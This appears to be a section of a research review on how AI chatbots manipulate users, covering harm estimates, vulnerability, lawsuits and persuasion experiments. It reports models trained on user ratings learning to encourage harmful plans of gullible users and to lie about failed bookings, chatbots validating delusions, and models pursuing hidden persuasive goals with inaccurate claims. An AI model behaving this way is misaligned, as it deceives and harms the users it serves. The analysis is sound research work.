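### From technique to damage

Akbulut and colleagues explain that manipulation leads to outcome harm only if it changes what someone believes or does and the change is against that person's interests. Adding how often a model uses the technique, and how bad the result is, gives a product:

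expected harm per conversation = P(the model uses the technique) × P(the technique changes the decision, if used) × P(the change is bad for the person, if it happens) × average severity of a bad change

The second factor should include only changes that the technique caused. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, users moved to harmful options in about 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one, so the manipulative assistant was responsible for about 33 percentage points.

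Suppose an investment assistant sometimes flatters users and occasionally makes up an expert. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Flattery | Fabricated expert |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that include it | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it changes the decision | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the change is bad | 40% | 80% |
| Average loss from a bad change | $200 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per conversation | $0.24 | $0.16 |

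In a million conversations, the assistant flatters 300,000 people. The flattery changes 3,000 decisions, 1,200 of them for the worse, and costs users $240,000. The assistant also cites a fabricated expert to 2,000 people, which changes 200 decisions, 160 of them for the worse, and costs users $160,000. Citing the fake expert costs an average of $80 per person, compared with 80 cents for flattery, but flattery costs more in total because it is so common.

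That order could easily change. If the assistant made up an expert in 0.4% of conversations, it would cost $320,000, more than flattery. A judge that wrongly flags even 1% of clean replies couldn't reliably distinguish 0.2% from 0.4%, so a developer might not know which problem was bigger.

The product also doesn't account for interactions between techniques. A user who likes the assistant may be quicker to believe in its expert, so the two losses can't just be added when both techniques appear in one conversation. Dollars are a poor unit for a lost friendship, and there is no agreed conversion rate. Political harm is even harder to measure, because a single changed vote rarely matters but ten thousand votes pushed the same way could decide an election.

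### Testing the risk ranking

El-Sayed and colleagues rank their mechanisms to decide which ones developers should work on first:

- Higher risk: deception, manipulative strategies
- Intermediate risk: anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, alteration of the choice environment
- Lower risk: personalisation

They rank mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm, because they think they can judge this without knowing the context. Gaslighting, for example, ranks high because it reduces a person's autonomy. Personalisation ranks low because an assistant can recommend the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its lower emissions without undermining either traveller's judgement. They acknowledge that the argument about speed might lead somebody to take a private jet, but that would be an outcome harm.

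This ranking covers what happens once a model uses a mechanism. It leaves out how common the mechanism is and how severe its results are, the first and last factors in the product. It addresses the two middle factors only through the double-impact assumption that people with less autonomy decide worse. In the invented example, it would put the fabricated expert above flattery, which is correct for a single reply but wrong across the million conversations. A ranking used to decide what to fix first should account for frequency.

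Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, and rated 0.076% of all conversations as severe. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily. In some of the conversations rated severe, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since many people never return to tell a chatbot what they did.

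Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. False precision, meaning unjustified detail about things nobody could know, was second, and made-up information was less common. This is a reason to move trust and rapport, which includes sycophancy, up the list.

The gap in frequency between validation and fabrication isn't decisive. False precision resembles the confident nonsense that El-Sayed and colleagues classify as deception, so counting it there would narrow the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 did the ratings, and validation is easier to detect in a transcript than an invented fact. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating could meet that standard while confusing moderate with severe. The frequencies also don't show whether validation or fabrication did more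 damage per conversation.

Removing personalisation might prevent more harm than its low rank suggests, because personalisation can strengthen the other mechanisms, which raises the second factor for each of them.

### What incident reports can add

Li and colleagues took their 499 cases from two public databases of AI incidents. They sorted the harms into 41 kinds and the causes into 14 "failure modes", such as malicious use (198 cases) and hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact (56 cases). Two researchers coded the incidents, assigning each up to two harms.

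These reports show that some routes from deception to harm have occurred in practice. Criminals have used fake recordings of executives to defraud companies, and an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the US stock market. Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, whereas the product above assumes that the person who changes her mind is the one who loses. For example, a company loses money when its employee obeys a fake executive.

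But incident reports can't provide the probabilities. Nobody knows how many scams failed, because failed attempts rarely make the news, and nobody has counted the conversations that caused no harm. Li and colleagues warn that sensational subjects like deepfakes may be overreported. Their databases also define an incident as a single event, so dependence that builds up over years is unlikely to appear. The databases recorded over-reliance once and "coercion/manipulation" four times, but we can infer very little from those counts about how common either is. Users may not even want to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

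The same label can also cover different harms in different papers. Autonomy is the largest category in Li and colleagues' taxonomy, with 178 cases, but 108 of these are impersonation or identity theft and 69 are losses of copyright or similar rights. Only one is a loss of agency, which is what El-Sayed and colleagues mean by autonomy harm.

Failure modes aren't mechanisms of influence either. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' presentation of the study, describes two men in China who made fake videos from photographs and used them to get past a tax authority's facial recognition. The fraud cost 500 million yuan (about $76 million) and counts as malicious use, but the videos only had to fool a machine, not persuade a person. The presentation also describes a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Li and colleagues attribute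 this to both hallucination and improper use, since he should have checked the citations. The 2024 scheme would list the invented cases under deception, with no entry for the lawyer's failure to check them.

Incident reports may not even establish that a decision was bad. In one of the 499 cases, a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down. Li and colleagues didn't know whether this was the wrong choice, so they followed their rule for unclear cases and assumed the worst. That effectively sets the third factor in the product to 1, which is sensible when deciding what to guard against but would exaggerate estimates of how much harm has occurred.

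## User vulnerability and context

The probabilities in the formula for expected harm are averages over everyone who uses a system. A false deadline might sway one user in a hundred overall but one in five of those who are already frightened. A $250 loss that barely affects one investor could leave another unable to pay her rent. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore add a map of "contextual conditions", covering the person who receives a message and the setting.

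| | Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Age | Adolescents and young adults are more impressionable |
| | Mental health | Bipolar disorder, for example, can increase risk-taking |
| | Mental state | Lonely people share slightly more information with companion agents |
| | Domain knowledge | People who know little about a subject may miss flaws in an argument |
| | Timing | The same message may work at one moment and fail at another |
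| | Social deprivation | Someone on a low income may find a promised reward hard to refuse |
| Setting | Politics | AI messages can change views on policy, and the harm may be large |
| | Law | Invented cases can lead to a poor legal strategy |
| | Medicine | Occasional wrong advice can injure someone |
| | Finance | A chatbot may advise without asking about changes in income |
| | Companionship | People are more prone to manipulation by a friend or partner |

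Most of the evidence about audiences comes from psychology, neuroscience and business research, and El-Sayed and colleagues expect it to hold for text from language models too. Some entries in their map are weakly supported. The loneliness finding is about how much people disclosed, not whether they changed their minds. For both bipolar disorder and domain knowledge, the map cites *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023), which has a table of psychological states and the settings where they could be a problem. But Strümke and colleagues offer that table only as an illustration, and the entry closest to domain knowledge is low cognitive ability, which is not the same as knowing little about a subject.

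A setting can also affect two factors in the formula in opposite directions. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people's core political beliefs are particularly hard to change, but that manipulating them does more harm if it succeeds. It therefore makes sense to test settings separately, as Akbulut and colleagues did for public policy, finance and health in three countries.

### What vulnerability changes

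The map groups all these conditions together, but they can affect a classification in different ways. A vulnerability can make a technique more likely to work, make the result worse, or turn an otherwise fair message into manipulation.

If a chatbot falsely promises $500 to anyone who switches banks, a man who can't cover this month's rent is more likely to switch than a man with plenty of savings. The promise is manipulative whoever reads it, and the first man's poverty only makes it more likely to change his decision.

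Suppose two women believe the same false deadline and each lose $250. They were equally easy to fool, but one had set the money aside for medicine. Her situation affects only the severity of the harm.

The last kind of case is the most awkward to classify because the category depends on what the user understands. Suppose an assistant accurately tells a customer that a fund charges "20% of returns above a 5% hurdle, subject to a high-water mark". This means the manager takes a fifth of any gain beyond 5%, but only after making up earlier losses. An accountant can weigh those terms, but someone who is still learning English may invest because they sound professional. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' note about unintelligible terminology, the sentence is rational persuasion for the accountant but veers towards manipulation for the learner.

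A rater therefore can't label the sentence without knowing who read it. The conversation may help, because three messages in halting English suggest that the reader isn't fluent, and the assistant saw those messages too. If the assistant had no such evidence, the 2024 definition gives no clear answer, because an output that is "likely" to degrade one reader's decision may be clear to most others.

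*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) distinguishes whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. A user's vulnerability matters to both questions. Exploiting a weakness is one sign of manipulation, and an otherwise acceptable nudge can become impermissible because of the user's vulnerability, how hard the action is to reverse, or how much power the persuader has. For example, renewing a customer's insurance by default may be fine if she can cancel with one click, but not if she has dementia and the contract lasts five years.

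Keeping the label and changing the verdict suits the insurance default better than the jargon, because the default works in much the same way on both customers. The jargon gives the accountant a reason but gives the learner none, so it influences them in different ways.

### Fixed groups and passing states

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if "permanent or momentary psychological characteristics" make it particularly difficult for them to choose autonomously and with full consideration of the consequences. These characteristics can be lasting, like an anxiety disorder, or passing, like an anxious evening. They also argue that vulnerability depends on context. Their table pairs low impulse control with in-game purchases, extreme mistrust with conspiracy theories, and sadness with shopping as compensation. Someone with low impulse control may face no special risk when asking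 an assistant to proofread a letter.

Rules more often name vulnerable groups. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, for instance, included a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Rules based on groups are easier to apply because a company can record a customer's age, whereas low impulse control, as Strümke and colleagues remark, isn't physically visible.

Critics usually object that group labels are both too broad and too narrow. A rule protecting "the elderly" covers a 75-year-old retired fund manager who understands the technology fund better than the assistant does. She may find the protection insulting, and it could leave her worse off if the assistant refuses to discuss risky investments with her. The same rule misses a 40-year-old lawyer whose husband died last week and who will sign anything to get the paperwork over with.

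The objection is much weaker for young children. Nearly all nine-year-olds have trouble seeing through a sales pitch, and that doesn't change from week to week, so labelling them vulnerable is seldom wrong. The objection is strongest for conditions that vary from one person or month to another, such as debt, grief and illness.

Sharma and colleagues looked for both temporary and lasting vulnerabilities, including mental health crises, major life changes and isolation. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations they analysed showed signs of severe vulnerability. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have roughly 300,000 such conversations a day. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to distort their beliefs or decisions, and the more often there were signs of actual distortion.

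That pattern doesn't show that vulnerability made the conversations more dangerous. The same model rated both the user's state and the danger of the conversation, so one rating could have influenced the other. People in a crisis may also ask more of the questions that chatbots answer badly.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in all, and another model rated on a scale of 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was.

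Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder also received concerning replies when they sought to depend on the chatbot or asked for help with a risky action. This supports Strümke and colleagues' view that a condition is dangerous only in certain contexts. Scores rose as conversations went on, and the risk was greatest when ordinarily supportive behaviour reinforced the user's condition. For example, agreeing that a new business idea is thrilling may be dangerous if the user hasn't slept for three nights, even if it would usually be harmless.

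Simulated healthy users with the same six aims received less concerning replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues infer that the risks are specific to vulnerable users. They are probably right, but the chatbots may not have behaved differently towards these users. The scoring model could read the user's messages, so the same encouraging reply might have scored 2 for a healthy user and 7 for one with signs of mania. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

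### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot can learn to treat susceptible people differently without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations.

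In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Most rewarded good advice, but the "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement. The background text given to the model implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the rest.

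A model can learn to treat gameable users differently even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose two of 100 users are gameable, and each user gives +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they dislike. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, while giving everyone encouragement earns −96. Giving good advice to 98 users and encouragement to the two gameable ones earns 100. The four extra points are a small reward, but training can still reinforce this behavior, because encouraging the two doesn't lower the scores from the other 98 as long as the model can tell them apart.

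Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this kind of behaviour:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell little, though the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In a task where the booking tool failed, the filtered model stopped lying that it had booked a ticket and instead nudged users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip.

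Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because nothing in the tests identified the user as susceptible.

The main weakness is that every user was simulated, and the model received a description of each user's character. The researchers report that the result didn't depend on describing gameable users as gullible, but a real chatbot would still have to identify such users from cues in the conversation. Later work suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

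In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

When the users' wishes were hidden, the model became more approving of everyone rather than learning to target particular users. The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and barely changed when there were none. Endorsement rose almost as much for posters at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request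 (13 points).

When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model again targeted users who sought validation. It endorsed at least 96% of these posters, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who did not seek validation.

By my arithmetic for the therapist, a model that can't tell users apart would be honest with everyone if most of them dislike flattery. Zhang and colleagues' model behaved differently partly because it rarely challenged users during training, so the other users had few chances to reward it for doing so. Wanting validation also isn't the same as being gullible. Still, the two studies together suggest that concealing who is susceptible may replace targeted harm with a smaller harm to everyone.

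Some developers have found ratings unreliable for more mundane reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, describes users giving a thumbs-up mostly at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. A model trained to predict those ratings therefore favoured flattery. The developers did not train directly on its predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies. They thus avoided the method Williams and colleagues tested, although users' approval still had some influence through the ranking.

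### Cases involving minors and people in distress

Simulated users can't be harmed. Public knowledge about real users comes largely from lawsuits, inquests and press interviews, which differ greatly in what they establish.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that chatbots on Character.ai had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotional and sexualised relationship that led to his suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. At that stage a court assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true, so the judge didn't find that the chatbots had manipulated him. In January 2026 the parties reported that they had agreed to settle, which ends a case without a court deciding what happened.

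The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Each side could be accurately describing part of the same long exchange, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and present itself as the only one who understands in another. Counting either kind of message therefore wouldn't settle the dispute.

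Older cases show the difference between evidence of what a system output and evidence that it caused harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes the prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot had assured him that he wasn't mad and that he would succeed. The court record is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't establish that he wouldn't have acted without it. Krook also reports that a British coroner found that recommended posts about self-harm had contributed to a teenager's death. This finding does address causation, but it concerns a recommender system rather than a chatbot.

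A court could find that a chatbot contributed to a death without identifying the mechanism, because it may only need to decide whether the product was defective or the company was careless. A researcher would also want to know whether the chatbot validated a delusion, pressed the user to keep chatting, or failed to detect that the user was in danger.

### Detecting vulnerability to protect people

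An assistant's ability to recognise a user in crisis can be used to help her, by speaking plainly, avoiding pressure and suggesting support, or to time a sales pitch. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but concedes this risk. Information about someone's emotional vulnerabilities also indicates which appeals are likely to work on her.

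Strümke and colleagues cite Facebook as an example of both uses. The company has offered suicide prevention tools for more than a decade. According to press reports of a leaked document, it also used models to identify users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure", and was interested in helping advertisers reach young people at such moments.

To check whether an advertising system targets people with low impulse control, Strümke and colleagues suggest that auditors train a second model to recognise low impulse control and see whether the two pick out the same people. The second model needs data about real people's conditions, and anyone who obtained the data could use it for targeting. The researchers consider collecting such data too risky and suggest generating artificial data instead. But they think it is more dangerous not to examine systems that may already detect vulnerability.

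*Explainability for identification of vulnerable groups in machine learning models* (2022) argues that existing fairness tools offer too little protection against the abuse of vulnerabilities. These tools typically compare how a system treats two groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each. But many mental health conditions have no clear set of identifying features. Equal treatment may also be the wrong goal, because a good assistant should respond differently to someone with mania who asks about emptying their savings account.

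Detection errors are a bigger problem for a company trying to protect vulnerable users than for one trying to exploit them. Suppose a detector correctly flags 95% of users who are in severe distress and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of one in 300, about 100 of every 30,000 conversations involve severe distress. The detector flags 95 of them and roughly 1,500 others, so most alarms are false, as can also happen when detecting rare manipulative cues. An advertiser can tolerate these errors, since the people wrongly flagged will mostly ignore the offer. A company that responds to every flag by blocking the conversation or calling for help will annoy or frighten about 16 people for each person in distress it reaches.

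Developers can sometimes avoid having to identify vulnerable users by protecting everyone. No user benefits from false deadlines, so a developer can forbid them without finding out who would fall for one. An assistant can also offer every customer a plain explanation of a fund's fees and let those who don't need it skip it. This approach should be the first choice wherever it works, because it needs no information about anyone's mental state.

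Some advice, such as counting calories, helps most people and harms a few. The assistant can ask whether the user is underweight or has had an eating disorder, but someone who is ill may deny it. The assistant then has to infer something from what the user writes. It could use that inference only to make its advice safer during the conversation, without storing it or passing it to whoever sells the advertising. Users would have to trust the company to follow these limits, since they can't see what it stores.

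## Experiments on whether manipulative techniques change minds

Users lose nothing from a ban on false deadlines, but the ban may not protect them much if false deadlines rarely change what anyone does. To find out, researchers have to let people talk to a persuasive model and then check what they believe and do. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

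### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third learned from static cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

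The researchers measured two kinds of belief change. A belief counted as strengthened if a participant who started out neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale (from 60 to 80, for example). It counted as flipped if a participant who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Participants could then act on their opinion. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could put some of their bonus payment towards a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, though participants didn't know this until afterwards. These are the shares of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts:

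| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
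| | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| | Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both chatbots had a significantly larger effect than the cards on six of the twelve outcomes, all in policy and finance. The chatbots differed significantly from each other on only three outcomes: strengthened belief in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. In each case, the chatbot instructed to manipulate changed more minds.

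### Reading the odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 of the 644 participants in the explicit condition strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 of 588 strengthened theirs and 489 did not, for odds of 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is 0.96/0.20, or about 4.8.

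With the chatbot, people were about 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their belief (49% versus 17%), not almost five times as likely.

In health, the chatbot in the non-explicit condition strengthened the beliefs of 300 of 600 participants, which gives odds of 1. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 315 of 546 people, which gives odds of 1.36. The odds ratio is therefore about 0.73, meaning that the chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

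Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But their odds ratios depend on the comparison group as well as the chatbot, and the comparison group's cards were far more persuasive in health. The health cards contained what looked like user reviews ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. In the explicit condition alone, the share of people who strengthened their belief was highest in health (59%) and lowest in finance (49%).

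The researchers acknowledge that stronger cards may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that safety training made the model less engaging when it discussed health. Participants in the non-explicit condition rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy.

The comparison between countries has a similar problem. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but each comparison combined all of a country's participants, including those who only read cards. The results therefore show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks as a whole, perhaps because people in some countries are more willing to sign petitions, but not that the chatbot's effect differed.

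### More cues, but few more changed minds

The policy conversations are the most informative about manipulation because the researchers counted cues only in these. The model used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between these conditions.

The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 2 percentage points more flipped beliefs in the non-explicit condition to about 10 more in the explicit one. The conditions also differed less than the two per-reply rates suggest, because each participant read at least five replies. If cues appeared at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations in the non-explicit condition would contain at least one, compared with about 84% in the explicit condition. Many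 participants in the non-explicit condition therefore probably encountered some manipulation.

It is also possible that some cues helped the model and others hurt it. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt in a conversation correlated with less change towards the model's side. Othering, and casting doubt on sources such as the news media, correlated with more change in belief.

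These results don't establish that guilt and fear backfire, because the model chose when to use each cue. It may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. Similarly, patients given the strongest drugs may die more often even if the drugs help, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest patients. To test whether guilt backfires, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by having the model add a guilt appeal to its third reply in half of the conversations.

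The positive correlations could also be misleading. One of the policies in India was to replace farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers, and one of the cards in favour argued that middlemen illegally divert cheap fertiliser to factories. A model making this argument might receive a mark for othering because it blames a group. If the argument persuades people because corruption is a good reason for reform, othering will appear to work even if the hostility towards middlemen has no effect.

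Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. The researchers used the usual 5% significance level without correcting for the number of correlations they tested. Testing eight cues against four outcomes would produce 32 correlations, and one or two of those would pass by chance. They tested fewer than that because they left out rare cues, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

The comparison with cards can't isolate manipulation either. A chatbot answers questions, responds to doubts and holds people's attention, so it might beat a set of cards without manipulating anyone. A better comparison would be a third chatbot that argued the same side honestly. The non-explicit condition comes close, but its model still used cues in 8.8% of replies and had a hidden goal. Participants often didn't seem to notice that goal. In the policy conversations, they rated the two chatbots 3.7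 and 3.5 out of 5 for giving "a balanced and objective perspective".

Finally, nobody could come to serious harm in these experiments. Someone who will risk a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice may be much more careful with their savings.

### Facts as the strongest technique

The most persuasive chatbots in recent experiments argue mostly by presenting facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers measured opinion change in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

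In one of their tests, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message GPT-4o had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Conversation itself seems to persuade people, so Gemini's lead over the cards may not have come from manipulation.

They also randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences.

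The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, though its uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but the instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would raise the number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation from about one (16% of 5.6 claims) to between six and seven (29.7% of 22.1 claims).

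The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones after accounting for the total number of claims.

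*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, all arguing by text about the same ten policies. In this preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, the AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

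The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. Many then returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when its messages were limited to roughly 50 words and delayed by about a minute and a half, to match how humans write. Without these restrictions, it sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly. The word limit cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell too, but only by about half as much.

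This is good evidence that the volume of writing matters, but the limits changed the length, speed and content of messages at once. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, but the researchers didn't vary that number on its own.

The researchers also tested whether the advantage extended to behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a conversation on another subject, it raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But fact-heavy conversation may not always be the best way to get people to act. The researchers cite an earlier study, by some of the same people, in which it was less effective at prompting political action.

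The changes in opinion mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### When manipulation looks like a good argument

Some of these conversations with AI probably met El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so people who talked to them may have ended up better informed.

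A false statistic isn't a fact, though, and a conversation in which six or seven of 22 claims are false contains a good deal of misrepresentation. Under the 2024 definition, that misrepresentation is manipulation if it is likely to degrade the person's decision. But someone counting the eight cues would miss it, because none of them covers false statistics.

Participants did not reliably notice the errors either. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

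What if every claim is true? The answer may depend on why a larger number of claims persuades people, which the 2026 experiments leave open. The researchers suggest three explanations:

- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- With more claims, the listener is more likely to hear the one that matters to her.
- People treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The first two are compatible with good reasoning. Someone deciding whether to support a new railway should be more convinced by five independent benefits than by one, and if she cares mostly about noise, she should hear about the noise. The third is a heuristic, and a model exploits it if it keeps adding weak points because long lists impress people, even if each point is true.

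Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group three strong arguments and another group the same three plus ten trivial ones. If the second group changed their minds more, and couldn't say afterwards what the extra ten were, the length of the list probably caused the difference.

The speed of the conversations would also have made it hard for even a conscientious participant to check all the claims. A conversation with 37 claims over 14 minutes, the typical length in these experiments, contains one about every 23 seconds. The unconstrained AI averaged nearly six claims per reply, and the software ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. No one will check every claim in a long book either, but its readers can stop for a week, and critics can read the same pages.

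Giving someone a lot of information becomes manipulative when it keeps them from weighing what they hear. The amount alone shouldn't count as manipulation, since people often ask for detailed answers. An experiment could test for this by giving people a written copy of the claims and a day to think before asking for their opinion. The effect should shrink if it depended on overwhelming them, but honest arguments should remain nearly as persuasive.

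### Hidden incentives and simulated resistance

Most people who consult a chatbot want help with a practical problem rather than a political debate. Shen and colleagues therefore built an experiment called PUPPET around everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Their 1,035 participants in the US and UK each had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o.

The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a hidden incentive meant to benefit people, or none, and it either received a profile of the user or did not, making six conditions. A model with a harmful incentive to increase dependence, for example, might tell a lonely person to come to it for everything. Participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", before and after the conversation.

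The researchers then assessed the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. The policy conversations, which used a different model and a less natural setting, also showed only a weak link between cues and outcomes.

However, Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of the change in this test. If the model wanted a participant to invest more, a move from 50 to 70 and a move from 50 to 30 both counted as 20 points. A technique that persuaded half of the participants and annoyed the other half into moving the opposite way could therefore appear to have a large effect. A technique that turned small moves in the wrong direction into small moves in the right direction would appear to have no effect. Detectors that often mislabel replies would also hide a real relationship.

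Language models asked to predict the belief change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning their predictions explained about 9% to 25% of the variation. Belief change is therefore at least partly predictable, even if a tally of techniques doesn't predict it.

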